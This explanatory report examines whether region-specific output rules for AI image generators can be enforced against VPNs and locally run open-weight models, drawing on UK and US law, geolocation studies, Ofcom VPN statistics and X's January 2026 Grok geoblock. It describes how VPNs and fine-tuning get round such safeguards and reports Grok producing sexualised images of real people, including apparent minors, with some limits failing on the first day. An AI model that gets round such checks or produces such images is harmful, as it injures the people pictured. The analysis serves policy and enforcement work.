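# Can country-specific rules for AI images be enforced against VPNs and locally run open-weight models?

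## What is a region-specific output rule, and where can it be applied?

Some AI image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, respond to the same description differently in different countries. For example, in January 2026 the social network X announced that it would stop its chatbot Grok from making pictures of real people in underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW reported. The United Kingdom is one of those jurisdictions, according to TechSpot's *X has blocked Grok editing images real people*. A free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis the morning after the announcement, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

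A region-specific output rule makes an AI system refuse or allow an output depending on the country the user appears to be in. A website cannot observe where a person is, so it usually estimates the country from the connection's numerical internet address, or IP address. This technique is called IP geolocation. A geoblock refuses access to a site, or to one of its features, to addresses that seem to be in a given country. A VPN, or virtual private network, relays a user's traffic through another computer, so the site receives that computer's address and estimates its country instead of the user's.

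### Why the answer differs from country to country

Companies write these rules because national laws on images differ. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a photograph-like intimate image of an adult who does not consent, under an amendment in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The main US federal statute on the subject, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), punishes people who publish such an image or threaten to. The two laws also define "intimate" differently. The English offence uses the definition in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, and the American one uses the definition in the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*.

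| Conduct, where the person shown is an adult who has not consented | England and Wales | United States, federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake intimate image and showing it to nobody | An offence | Outside the 2025 Act, which begins at publishing or threatening to publish |
| Asking someone else to make one | An offence, even if nobody makes the image, and wherever in the world the other person is | Outside the 2025 Act |
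| A picture in underwear | Can count as intimate when only underwear covers the breasts, buttocks or genitals, unless people ordinarily see such a thing in public | Seems to fall outside, since the definition turns on uncovered body parts or sexual content |

The right-hand column understates American law as a whole. Individual states have passed their own statutes on intimate images, and some, including New York's, expressly cover digitally created pictures, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The federal offence is narrower than the word "publish" suggests. For a picture of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Congress left "publish" undefined, so a court might decide that sending an image to one other person does not count.

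A company that wants to follow these laws has to turn them into rules it can apply to prompts and pictures. The English offence depends on whether the person in the picture consented and on what the maker reasonably believed, and a prompt carries no reliable evidence of either. The company can check only what the user requests and what the picture shows, which pushes it towards a rule broader than the law. X's geoblock explicitly includes bikinis as well as underwear, although people ordinarily see bikinis on a beach and such a picture may well fall outside the English definition. The country is also not always the right unit for a rule. The table's middle column describes England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own criminal law, and in the United States the law can differ between states.

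Another British law, the Online Safety Act 2023, puts duties on companies that run user-to-user services (where people encounter what other users post), search services, or services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Ofcom's *Online safety rules* lists social media, private messaging, discussion forums and file-sharing among the regulated services. The Act applies regardless of a company's home country. According to Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025), a service is covered if it has "links with the UK", such as a significant number of British users or Britain as a target market. The *Online Safety Act 2023* adds a further test for user-to-user and search services, which is whether people in the UK can use the service and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant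 harm to them. The duties concern only users in the UK, so a provider can treat everyone else differently. In February 2026, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, pictures that a chatbot made without searching the internet generally fell outside the Act unless they were pornographic or users could share them with other users of the chatbot. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* describes two further Acts, passed at the end of April 2026, that gave ministers powers to change this by regulation.

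### How a model turns a prompt into a picture

Where a company can apply its rule depends on how the technology works. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released to the public in 2022, is a well-documented example. In training, software adds random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures and adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network can predict the noise and so remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, while an encoded version of the prompt steers each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed form of the picture and expands the result at the end. *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), the law firm Orrick's account of a copyright case over the model, describes the process more formally as sampling from probability distributions learned from the training data.

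In that same case, which the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The case was about copyright, but the finding also matters for output rules. Because the weights do not store pictures, the file has no entry for "real people in underwear" that a developer could switch off for British users. The model draws such pictures using numbers it also uses to draw faces, fabric and beaches. Further training can weaken the model's ability to draw them, but it does so for every user of the file.

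A developer runs a hosted service if it keeps a model's weights on its own computers and lets people send prompts over the internet. If it publishes the weights for anyone with suitable hardware to download and run, the model is an open-weight model. Local use means running such a model on one's own computer, with no connection to a provider. Some developers offer the same model both ways. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, a start-up's launch page for a family of image models, advertises both a hosted interface and downloadable weights. The version with four billion weights needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, which the company considers within reach of consumer graphics cards.

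Anyone who has the weights can also train them further on new examples. The result, called a fine-tune, produces different images from the original model. It can imitate a particular painter's style, for example, or make a kind of picture that the developer had tried to prevent. People share models and fine-tunes on websites called model hubs, of which Hugging Face is one of the largest.

### The four places where a rule can sit

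A developer can try to build a rule into a model's weights, mainly by choosing the training data. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the model's Hugging Face page, reports that the company filtered several categories of sexual material, and known child sexual abuse material, out of its training data. The developer has sole control of this step, but only until release. The network's inputs are encoded text, noise and sometimes a picture to edit, none of which indicates the user's country unless somebody adds it.

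A developer could, in principle, train a model to refuse certain images whenever the prompt carries a tag for the United Kingdom. On a hosted service, the provider would attach the tag. When the model runs locally, the user would have to attach it, so the rule would bind only users who chose to obey it. Publishing a stricter model file for British users has much the same problem, because nothing restricts the file to the country the developer intended it for.

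A hosted service offers far more places to apply a region-specific rule than the weights do. The provider runs ordinary software around the weights for accounts, payments and logs, and usually one or more output filters, which are separate programs that check a prompt or a finished image and block it if it breaks a rule. The provider can change any of this software quickly. Orrick reports that during the Getty litigation Stability blocked the prompts that had produced allegedly infringing pictures, and Getty dropped that part of its claim. A hosted service also receives an IP address with each request and often has a billing address, so it has some evidence of the user's country.

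Google's video generator Veo seems to have a region-specific output rule. In a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation*, a customer in Sweden wrote that, according to the documentation, in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa the setting for generating people has only one valid value, adults. The customer complained that the service rejected even that value. This is one user's paraphrase and weak evidence of Google's actual policy, but it illustrates how a single setting can vary by region while the model stays the same.

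The operator of a model hub decides who may download a file. It receives the visitor's internet address at that moment, so it can geoblock a country, and it can also ask for more than an address. The European Open Source AI Index lists the weights of FLUX.2-dev, another Black Forest Labs model, as "gated" on Hugging Face, which means that visitors must meet a condition, typically logging in and accepting terms, before they can download. The hub does not receive the prompts that people later type at home, so it can withhold a whole model from a country but cannot supply the model and block one kind of picture. A hub's geoblock is therefore a rule about distribution, not output, unless the hub also runs an image generator on its own site and so acts as a hosted service. Its information about location ends with the download, so it cannot tell whether someone who downloaded the file in Dublin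 later takes it to London on a laptop.

The last place to apply a rule is the user's own machine, where the user controls everything, including whether a filter runs. The computer may have a time zone and a location setting, but image software doesn't need to check them, and the developer receives no information about where a local user is. NVIDIA's *FLUX.2 klein 4B*, the chip maker's page for the same model, advises users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls, and makes them responsible for obeying the applicable law. This is sensible advice for a business that builds an app on the model, since the business becomes a provider and can filter what its customers receive, but it relies on self-restraint when the user is a person who wants a forbidden image.

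### One file in every country

Whether a provider can apply different rules in different regions depends on whether it runs the model itself or distributes it as a file. A hosted service generates each image on a computer the provider controls, after a request that carries some sign of where it came from, so it can refuse a user in London and serve one in Los Angeles with the same weights. A downloaded file contains the same weights wherever it is used, and the provider doesn't process the user's requests.

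People could download Stable Diffusion's weights from sites such as Hugging Face or use the model through Stability's own interfaces, according to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The model drew hundreds of thousands of downloads. A British output rule in the company's own interface would have applied to requests made there, but it would not have affected copies already on private computers.

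Output rules change over time as well as from country to country, and this raises the same problem. When a country passes a new law, a provider can adjust its service before the law takes effect. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models in the EU, the United States, China and the UK, points out that developers cannot recall a model once it is released, and that fine-tuning can defeat its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 likewise judges misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The English offence of creating intimate images came into force that same month and applied to people who already had image models on their computers, but it did not change the models themselves.

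A developer that publishes weights thus has less precise options than one that only runs a service. It can build the strictest country's restriction into the weights for everyone, so that users in California get a model shaped by English law, at least until somebody fine-tunes the restriction away. Or it can leave the restriction out and rely on downstream services, hubs and users to apply it. A hosted service can apply each country's rule only to users in that country, provided it estimates their location correctly.

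## How does a service tell where a user is, and how often does a VPN hide it?

When someone in Leeds asks a hosted service for a picture that it refuses to British users, the request travels over their home broadband and carries an IP address so that the service can reply. The service looks up this address in a geolocation database. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) explains that these databases divide IP addresses into ranges of consecutive numbers and give each range one predicted location. The range containing the Leeds address is labelled "GB", so the service applies its British rule and either refuses the picture or switches on a stricter output filter.

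If the same person turns on a VPN with a server in the Netherlands, the lookup returns "NL", the software applies the Dutch rule, and the service may draw the picture. The British rule still refuses every request labelled "GB", but the VPN has changed the label, so the provider can't solve the problem by rewriting the rule or retraining the model. It needs better evidence of where the user is.

Putting a chatbot in front of an image generator can add a second weakness. The provider usually gives the chatbot written instructions before each conversation, and these could state the user's country and the rules that apply there. The rules then hold only as far as the model follows them. Ordinary code that receives the country label "GB" runs the British branch every time, but a language model processes the provider's instructions and the user's messages together and produces a probable response.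 It may therefore fail to apply the instruction in a long conversation, get British law wrong, or respond as if a user's claim to be somewhere else were true. The VPN problem also remains, because the label in the instructions comes from the same lookup. A more dependable design keeps the label outside the conversation and uses it to choose an output filter, which works even when the chatbot fails to apply the rules.

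### How often is the country right?

For people who do not hide their address, the country label is nearly always right. In March 2026, Nabi and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested four commercial databases against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. Some observations came from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, and others from internet speed tests at schools with recorded coordinates. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country.

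The databases did much worse on distance. The median error was between 3 and 16 kilometres on fixed connections, depending on the database, and between 179 and 207 kilometres on mobile networks. Mobile operators often route subscribers from a wide area through shared addresses, and about 70% of the address ranges that cover mobile networks span more than 100 kilometres. An error of that size within Britain does not affect a UK-wide rule, because the database still returns "GB", but it does affect rules that cover only part of the country. The English offence of creating intimate images does not apply in Scotland, and Newcastle is less than 179 kilometres from Edinburgh. American state laws have the same problem. The mobile figures may overstate the problem in Britain, though, since most of the mobile observations came from schools in poorer countries, where the databases are generally less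 accurate.

Country errors also come in clusters, because a database labels whole ranges of IP addresses and one wrong label misplaces everyone in the range. Two of the databases each placed 167 Fijian satellite connections in the United States, and most of the European errors involved neighbouring countries such as Germany and France. An image service therefore applies another country's rule to the same small group of users day after day, while almost everyone else gets the right one.

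Nabi and colleagues removed any address that turned up at more than one device or school, because it might belong to a VPN or a shared gateway. This was sensible for their purposes, but it means that their "under 1%" figure measures how well databases place people who are not hiding, not how often a geoblock fails. Their observations are also not a random sample of internet users, so 1% of observations need not be 1% of people.

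Studies of harder cases report lower accuracy. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the best database reached 78.3% city-level accuracy, but the test used servers that network operators open to the public for diagnosing faults, and a city is harder to identify than a country. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) describes a method that uses network delay to correct the locations of suspicious addresses. According to that method, about 1,900 of the corrected addresses (30%) had been assigned to the wrong country. This figure covers only addresses that already looked anomalous, so it doesn't apply to ordinary users. The databases had placed too many of these addresses in the United Kingdom, France and Germany. A machine abroad mislabelled "GB" would wrongly get the British rule.

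### What other evidence could a service check?

A VPN changes a user's IP address but not their bank, phone number or device clock. A service can therefore check the address against such evidence, though each kind has its own drawbacks.

| Evidence | What it indicates | Cost in privacy | Whom it misplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country on the account | Where the user claimed to live at sign-up | Small | People who have moved, and people who entered a false country |
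| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued it | Links the user's requests to a legal identity | Expatriates who keep a card from home; it gives no help with free accounts |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | Links the account to something most people keep for years | People who kept their number after moving |
| Device location | Where the device is now, often to within metres | High, since it can reveal a home and a daily routine | Few people who share it honestly, but some refuse permission and others alter what their device reports |
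| Browser language and time zone | The settings on the user's device | Small by itself, though it helps sites recognise the same person again | Travellers, emigrants, and speakers of a language that many countries share |
| Network delay | A limit on how far away a computer can be | Small | People with slow or congested connections |

The types of evidence in the table show different things about a user. A card shows where somebody banks, which may not be where they are. A British tourist using hotel Wi-Fi in Spain has a Spanish IP address, a British card, a British phone number and a browser set to British English. The person in Leeds who connects through a VPN server in Spain presents the same combination. If the service treats the mismatch as evasion, it wrongly applies the British rule to the tourist, and if it ignores the mismatch, it lets the person in Leeds avoid the rule. Device location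 could separate the two, but it is the most intrusive evidence in the table. A service might also look at what people ask for, since somebody who keeps requesting pictures of minor British politicians is probably British. That would mean profiling users by their prompts, which would reveal more about their nationality or interests than their location.

Information that users supply about themselves is reliable only if they are honest. Users can choose any country from a menu on a sign-up page, just as they can enter a false date of birth in an age check that doesn't ask for proof. In *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey by BMG Research for the UK government, 45% of children who had got past an age check by posing as somebody else mentioned using a false date of birth.

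Stronger evidence of a user's location has to be stored or processed somewhere, which creates a risk of leaks. In 2025 hackers compromised a contractor that handled age verification for the chat service Discord and exposed about 70,000 users' photographs of government identity documents, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Monitoring UK VPN Use Due to Circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025). A service that demanded identity documents to work out which country's image rule applied would take on a similar risk.

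Network delay is harder to fake than a menu choice, because there is a physical limit to how fast a signal can travel. *ICLab* (2019) describes a censorship-measurement platform that connected through VPN servers around the world, whose researchers needed to check that the servers were in the countries the VPN companies advertised. They timed round trips between each server and computers in known places, assuming that data covers at most 153 kilometres per millisecond over long distances, about half the speed of light. If a server is *d* kilometres from one of these computers, the round trip must take at least 2*d*/153 milliseconds. London and New York are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so a round trip between them takes at least 73 milliseconds. If a server advertised as being in New York answers a computer in London within 20 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,530 kilometres from London,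 so the advertised location must be wrong.

The VPN companies in that study advertised servers in 216 countries, but the researchers could confirm servers in only 55 of them. Their test was deliberately cautious and probably rejected some servers that were in the advertised country. Still, a VPN server's advertised country appears to be poor evidence even of where the server is.

Locating the user behind the server is even harder, because timing the server locates only the server. To detect a relay, a service would have to compare how quickly the server and the user's browser reply, and treat the browser's extra delay as a sign of one. By the same arithmetic, a relay in New York adds at least 73 milliseconds for a user in London. A relay in Dublin, about 460 kilometres from London, may add only 6, and delays on a busy home Wi-Fi network can easily vary by more than that. The extra time also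 gives only an upper limit on the user's distance from the relay and no direction, so a service cannot establish from it alone that somebody is in the UK.

### Can a service recognise a VPN?

A service might instead check only whether an address belongs to a VPN, which is easier than locating the user. It usually does this by comparing the address with a list of known VPN addresses. *A Multi-Functional Web Tool for Comprehensive Threat Detection Through IP Address Analysis* (2024) rates such lists as highly accurate for well-known commercial VPNs and less effective for custom or obscure ones. It also warns that legitimate services can use similar techniques and trigger false alarms. These judgements are qualitative, and the paper gives no error rates for them.

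Another clue is the kind of network an address belongs to. People mostly browse from home, work or mobile connections, so a visitor with a data-centre address is probably a piece of software or someone connecting through a relay. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested this by sending AI web-browsing agents to websites built to record their visits. Some agents connected straight from data centres, with addresses that reputation services already flag. Others used residential proxies, which relay traffic through home connections whose addresses have a good reputation. The study concluded that data-centre addresses are still a significant signal but that the address alone is becoming less useful. Because it tested software agents, its results are not detection rates for people using VPNs, but the principle still applies, since a website receives the same kind of address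 in both cases.

Judging a VPN detector requires knowing both the share of VPN connections it catches and the share of other connections it wrongly flags. Even a low rate of wrong flags can matter when few visitors use a VPN, because it applies to a much larger group. In an invented example, a site has a million daily visitors, 3% of them behind a VPN, and a detector that catches 90% of VPN connections and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 27,000 VPN users and 19,400 other visitors, so about four in ten of the flagged visitors would be there by mistake. The same effect occurs when detecting any rare behaviour.

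Even with a perfect VPN detector, a service would know only that the address is no guide to the user's country. It could refuse every VPN user, apply its strictest rule to all of them, or ask for further evidence, but each option would also affect people who have no interest in forbidden images. In BMG's survey, children who had used a VPN most often gave privacy as a reason (30%), while 19% mentioned using public Wi-Fi more safely and 17% wanted British content while abroad. Another 13% had no specific reason or simply left it on. Among parents who reported a VPN in the household, 34% said they had set it up on the Wi-Fi to cover every device, so anyone who opens an image app on that network appears to be wherever the VPN server is, whether or not they chose to use a VPN.

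### How many people in Britain use a VPN?

The best British evidence on how often people use VPNs to hide their location comes from age checks on pornography and other material harmful to children. The children's safety duties in the Online Safety Act took effect on 25 July 2025, and services began to check the ages of British visitors. A VPN can help a user avoid these checks in the same way it can help them avoid a region-specific rule on AI output.

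Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), published in July, estimates that 2.2 million people in the UK, about 3% of the population, use a VPN each day, up from 1.2 million before the age checks began. Ofcom's earlier figures were lower. In a letter quoted by ISPreview, its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, wrote that daily users had temporarily doubled to around 1.5 million, then fallen to around 1 million by the end of September 2025. The Independent put the starting figure in that earlier series at about 650,000, and BMG Research cites an Ofcom figure of 900,000 for November.

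| Source of Ofcom's estimate | Before 25 July 2025 | Peak | Latest published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia, for the 2025 figures | About 650,000 | Around 1.5 million, in summer 2025 | About 900,000, in November 2025 |
| Similarweb, for the July 2026 report | 1.2 million | None given | 2.2 million, from data extracted in May 2026 |

Ofcom had switched its data supplier from Apptopia to Similarweb, according to a footnote in the July report. Apptopia's numbers were lower and dropped after the first spike, while Similarweb's show a lasting rise. Even for the weeks before the checks began, Similarweb's estimate is almost twice Apptopia's. The increase from the earlier 900,000 to 2.2 million therefore mostly reflects the change of supplier, and doesn't show that VPN use more than doubled over the winter.

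Comparisons within each series are safer. Similarweb's figures imply a rise of 83%. Apptopia's imply that use more than doubled in the summer and was still almost 40% above its starting level in November. Both show a jump when the checks arrived and higher use months later, but the later increase is about 250,000 daily users in Apptopia's figures and about a million in Similarweb's. Part of that gap could be real growth between November and the following spring, which the published Apptopia figures do not cover.

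Outsiders have little way to tell which supplier's data is more accurate. In *VPN usage monitoring services* (2026), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, Ofcom named Apptopia and said that it manually audited the data for accuracy. Ofcom refused to release the company's methods or a monthly series, citing commercial interests and the need for frank internal discussion.

The 2.2 million figure also covers only apps on iPhones, Android phones and similar mobile devices, so it leaves out VPN software on laptops and VPNs built into home routers. But it includes everyone who opens a VPN app to protect a connection in a café or to watch foreign television. It is probably too low as a count of all VPN users and far too high as a count of people evading a rule. Ofcom says it cannot tell from the data why anyone used a VPN.

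VPNs also make it harder to judge whether a location-based rule has worked. After the age checks began, Similarweb's estimate of daily UK visitors to about 21,000 pornography sites fell by roughly a third. The estimate includes people who switched on a VPN at the start of a visit but not those who were already connected to one. Some of the missing visitors may therefore have kept visiting through foreign IP addresses. Others probably cut down, since 47% of adults in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, said they were watching less pornography. Similarly, if an AI company introduced a British rule and requests labelled "GB" fell, it could not tell from that alone whether fewer people in Britain were getting the images.

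### How many use one to get around a rule?

Surveys of children come closer to measuring evasion because they record why respondents used a VPN. Ofcom surveyed 11 to 17-year-olds in Great Britain in March 2026 and found that a quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months. Only 5% of all the children said they had used one in that period to reach age-restricted features or content meant for older people. On these figures, about four in five of the young VPN users had not used one for this purpose, or did not admit to it.

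The widely reported figure of 7% comes from BMG's survey of 2,299 children of the same ages across the UK in May 2026. Among those who had used a VPN, 22% gave reaching age-restricted websites, apps or games as a reason, which BMG converts to 7% of all children. BMG asked for reasons from the 26% of children who said they had ever used a VPN, and from about another 4% who had not mentioned a VPN at first but later reported using similar tools. Including the second group would explain the 7%, since 22% of 26% is less than 6%.

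A separate question in the same survey produced a higher number, with 10% of all children saying they had got past an age check using "settings or tools" that made them seem to be in another country. BMG avoided the word "VPN" so as not to teach children the method, which made the question less precise. Of those who explained their method, 60% mentioned a VPN and 17% had changed the region setting on a device or app, which shows that some services still rely on a setting the user controls. Of those who had changed their apparent location, 64% found it easy to get past the check.

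Other surveys are hard to compare with these. Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, also reported 7% in May 2026, but that is the share of children who had used a VPN to bypass age checks. The nearest equivalent in BMG's survey is 27%, which covers location-changing tools of any kind. Ofcom cites a February 2026 survey in which 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN at some time. BMG found 31% for the same age group, and Ofcom's own March survey found 31% for the previous six months. The 77% figure is the outlier, and the gap is too wide to be chance. It probably comes from differences in whom each survey recruited and how it worded the question.

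All these answers depend on what children will admit. Ofcom warns that this may make both of its 5% estimates too low, the one for VPN use to reach restricted material and the one for getting round strict age checks by any method. BMG generally started its survey with a parent, who then passed the device to the child. A child who suspects that a parent may look at the answers has a reason to leave things out.

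Children also had easier ways around age checks than a VPN. In BMG's survey, 24% of all children had got past a check by pretending to be somebody else, and 37% had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check. Similarly, a user whose image request is refused can look for another service that will accept it.

One of BMG's questions bears more directly on geoblocks, which depend on location rather than age. Among children who had used a VPN, 27% did so to reach particular websites, apps or games, and 53% of that group said the content was not available in their country. That is about one in seven of the children who had used a VPN, or roughly 4% of all children. "Not available" covers television programmes and games as well as anything a service withheld for legal reasons, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many children evade legal restrictions.

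None of these figures measures how many people used a VPN to get a picture that an AI service refuses to make in their country. The surveys cover children, but image rules apply to adults too. The app data include adults but don't show why they used a VPN. Multiplying Ofcom's 2.2 million by BMG's 22% would not give a valid estimate of AI rule evasion, because people who want a forbidden picture may be much more or much less likely to use a VPN than teenagers who want to play a game.

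An AI company could get a better estimate from its own records. If it requires an account, it can count how often it refuses a request labelled "GB" and then, within minutes, receives a similar request from the same account labelled with another country. Very few users could change country that quickly by travelling, so the new label would usually indicate a VPN. The count would miss anyone who had the VPN on from the start or opened a second account, so it would give a minimum for how often people use a VPN to get around a refusal.

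## What happened when Grok's image rules were made to depend on place?

X introduced its region-specific rule for Grok in a hurry, about two weeks into a scandal over sexualised pictures of real people. Grok is a chatbot built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. People could tag the Grok account in a post on X and get a picture back in a public reply, open a Grok tab inside X, or use Grok's separate app or website. X's rules differed between these products, so a result from one may not hold for another.

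### A flood of edits, then a paywall

In late December 2025 users began giving Grok photographs of women, and sometimes of children, and asking it to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge to 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the sample, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of those images, 81% showed people who presented as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages from the images.

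The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour, The Decoder reports. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, had found a similar rate of about 6,700 an hour over a period of different length, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company finally blocks nude image generation*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, estimates that at least 23,000 images amounted to child sexual abuse material.

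X first responded on 8 January by limiting the feature to paying subscribers, regardless of location. In a passage quoted by Cyber Daily, X later argued that this would help it hold abusers accountable, presumably because a payment ties an account to a real person. Ashley St Clair, one of the women whom users had targeted, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts responsible already had verified status, which X sells. "It's not effective at all," she said. The restriction also seems to have been incomplete at first, since Social Media Today reported that some users who didn't pay claimed they could still make images.

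Some governments blocked Grok rather than wait for X to do more. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first, both saying that pornographic material was unacceptable, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The Philippines also blocked it.

A service applies a geoblock itself, whereas a national block relies on the country's internet providers to stop carrying traffic to the service. A VPN can defeat this too, because the provider then handles only a connection to the VPN's server. Grok is also harder to block because it runs inside X as well as on its own website. If providers block only the website, people can still reach the Grok account on X. Grok reportedly remained reachable in Malaysia and Indonesia after the blocks, and either weakness could explain that.

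### What X's statement covered

X's safety team posted its new rules late on 14 January. They combined a limit on editing, a limit on free accounts and a geoblock, and each applied to a slightly different set of products.

| What X restricted | Products in X's wording | Where | Which users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing | The Grok account | No place given | All, including paying subscribers |
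| Creating or editing any image | The Grok account on X | No place given | Free users lose access |
| Generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | The Grok account and "Grok in X" | Only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" | All |

Reports disagreed about which of X's restrictions applied worldwide. Kurtenbach reported for the Associated Press that the editing limit applied only where such edits are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the editing block as worldwide and only the generation block as local. The Record considered it unclear which ability X was blocking everywhere and which it was only geoblocking.

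X's wording supports the worldwide reading. X said the editing restriction applied to all users, though that could mean only that subscribers weren't exempt. Two paragraphs later, it attached a condition about jurisdictions to generation but not to editing, and it could have used the same wording if it had wanted to limit the editing restriction to certain countries.

The difference matters because editing and generating tend to affect different people. An image model may be able to draw a famous politician from a name alone, since its training data probably included many captioned pictures of them. It usually needs a photograph to draw a private individual. In the AI Forensics study, Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images. If that figure is roughly right, most of the people pictured had more to gain from the worldwide editing block than from the geoblock.

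The editing block was narrower in another way, though. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* pointed out that X set different rules for people who tagged the Grok account and people who used the Grok tab. The editing block covered only the account. The geoblock covered both, but it applied to "generating" images, and X did not explain whether altering someone's photograph in the tab counted as generating one. If it didn't, neither restriction covered edits made in the tab. As X worded them, neither restriction covered Grok's separate app or website.

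X's statement did not name the countries, and X does not appear to have published a list since. An outsider who gets a forbidden picture in Portugal, for example, therefore cannot tell whether the geoblock failed or X never meant it to apply there. The phrase "where it's illegal" does not identify the countries either. TechSpot's report counted the United Kingdom among the blocked countries, but on 14 January the offence of creating an intimate image had not yet taken effect there, although sharing one without consent was already a crime. This made little difference for the Grok account, which posted its pictures publicly and so created and shared them together. For pictures made privately in the Grok tab, X was either going further than the criminal law or preparing for the change.

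A geoblock of this kind also applies based on where the user is, regardless of where the person pictured lives. A user in a country outside the block could ask for a picture of a woman in Dublin, and the geoblock would not protect her, whatever Irish law provides. The Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called X's restrictions "not enough" the day after the announcement, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026).

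### Did the limits hold?

When a reporter gets a forbidden picture out of Grok, the fault may lie in location detection, the filter or the policy. The service may have placed a British user in another country. It may have located the user correctly but missed a request it should have refused. Or the rule may never have covered that product or country, in which case the technology worked as X designed it to.

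On the evening of 14 January, within hours of X's statement, journalists using a free account could still make revealing pictures of a person in a bikini with the Grok app, according to an article on Techyes that appears to be The Verge's. This looks like a gap in the policy, since X's wording didn't cover the separate app. But X may also have needed more time to bring the change to every user.

The picture that Kurtenbach reported from California the next morning is harder to classify. If X does not count California among the places where such pictures are illegal, the geoblock was not meant to stop it. If someone had the Grok account edit a real photograph to make it, the worldwide editing block should have stopped it, and so should the paywall, because the user's account was free. The failure would then lie in the filter or the account check. Neither explanation has much to do with location.

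That afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images with an editing function attached to pictures on X. X had promised to reserve editing "via the Grok account" for subscribers, so this may be another route that its wording didn't cover. The finding is evidence about the paywall more than about clothing, since the newspaper established only that free users could edit images.

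These results show that Grok's limits failed in some cases on the first day, but not how often Grok refused. Only the Californian result has a clear location. None of them shows what happened when someone in a blocked country turned on a VPN, which a test of the geoblock would need to include.

Such a test would compare the same requests, from the same kind of account in Britain, with and without a VPN. In an invented example, Grok fulfils 10 of 100 forbidden requests without a VPN and 70 of 100 through a VPN server in a country where X allows the pictures. The first 10 show how often the filter fails when the location is right, and the extra 60 show how much the rule depends on the location being right. A tester who tested only with the VPN might blame the filter for all 70 failures.

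Ofcom had the means to do something like this. In its *Transparency notice*, it announced research on X, and on Grok within X, for February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it managed itself. Ofcom included no results from that research in its October update on the case.

The October update does describe changes to the separate app and website. Ofcom said that around the time the investigation opened, xAI had brought in restrictions to stop people using stand-alone Grok to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom gave no exact date, so the app that the journalists tested on 14 January may not yet have had them. Ofcom also mentioned no country limit, so it is unclear whether the restrictions apply worldwide.

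After further talks with Ofcom, the company blocked people with UK IP addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with stand-alone Grok's image tools. It also stopped its companion chatbots, characters that users talk to, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. If the image restriction relies on the IP address alone, as Ofcom's description suggests, a VPN with a foreign server would bypass it. Ofcom says it will keep monitoring how the company applies these restrictions.

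### Why Ofcom investigated X and not xAI

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two days before X announced its geoblock. The investigation concerns X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides the social network, but not xAI, which made the model. Ofcom's reason is how the Online Safety Act defines the services it covers.

In an update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them, and cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that doesn't meet all three conditions comes under the Act, but the Act doesn't cover everything it produces. The illegal content duties in Part 3 apply to an AI-generated image only if users share it with one another or come across it in search results. Part 5 requires services that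 publish pornography themselves to have checks that keep children from seeing it.

The same picture can therefore fall under different rules depending on how someone made it. Suppose a user wants a picture of a colleague in underwear, one that counts as an intimate image but isn't pornographic.

- If the user tags the Grok account on X, the picture appears in a public reply. X is a user-to-user service, so its duties to prevent and remove illegal content apply.
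- If the user makes the picture in a stand-alone chatbot that doesn't search the web, and other users of the chatbot cannot see it, the picture falls outside the Act.
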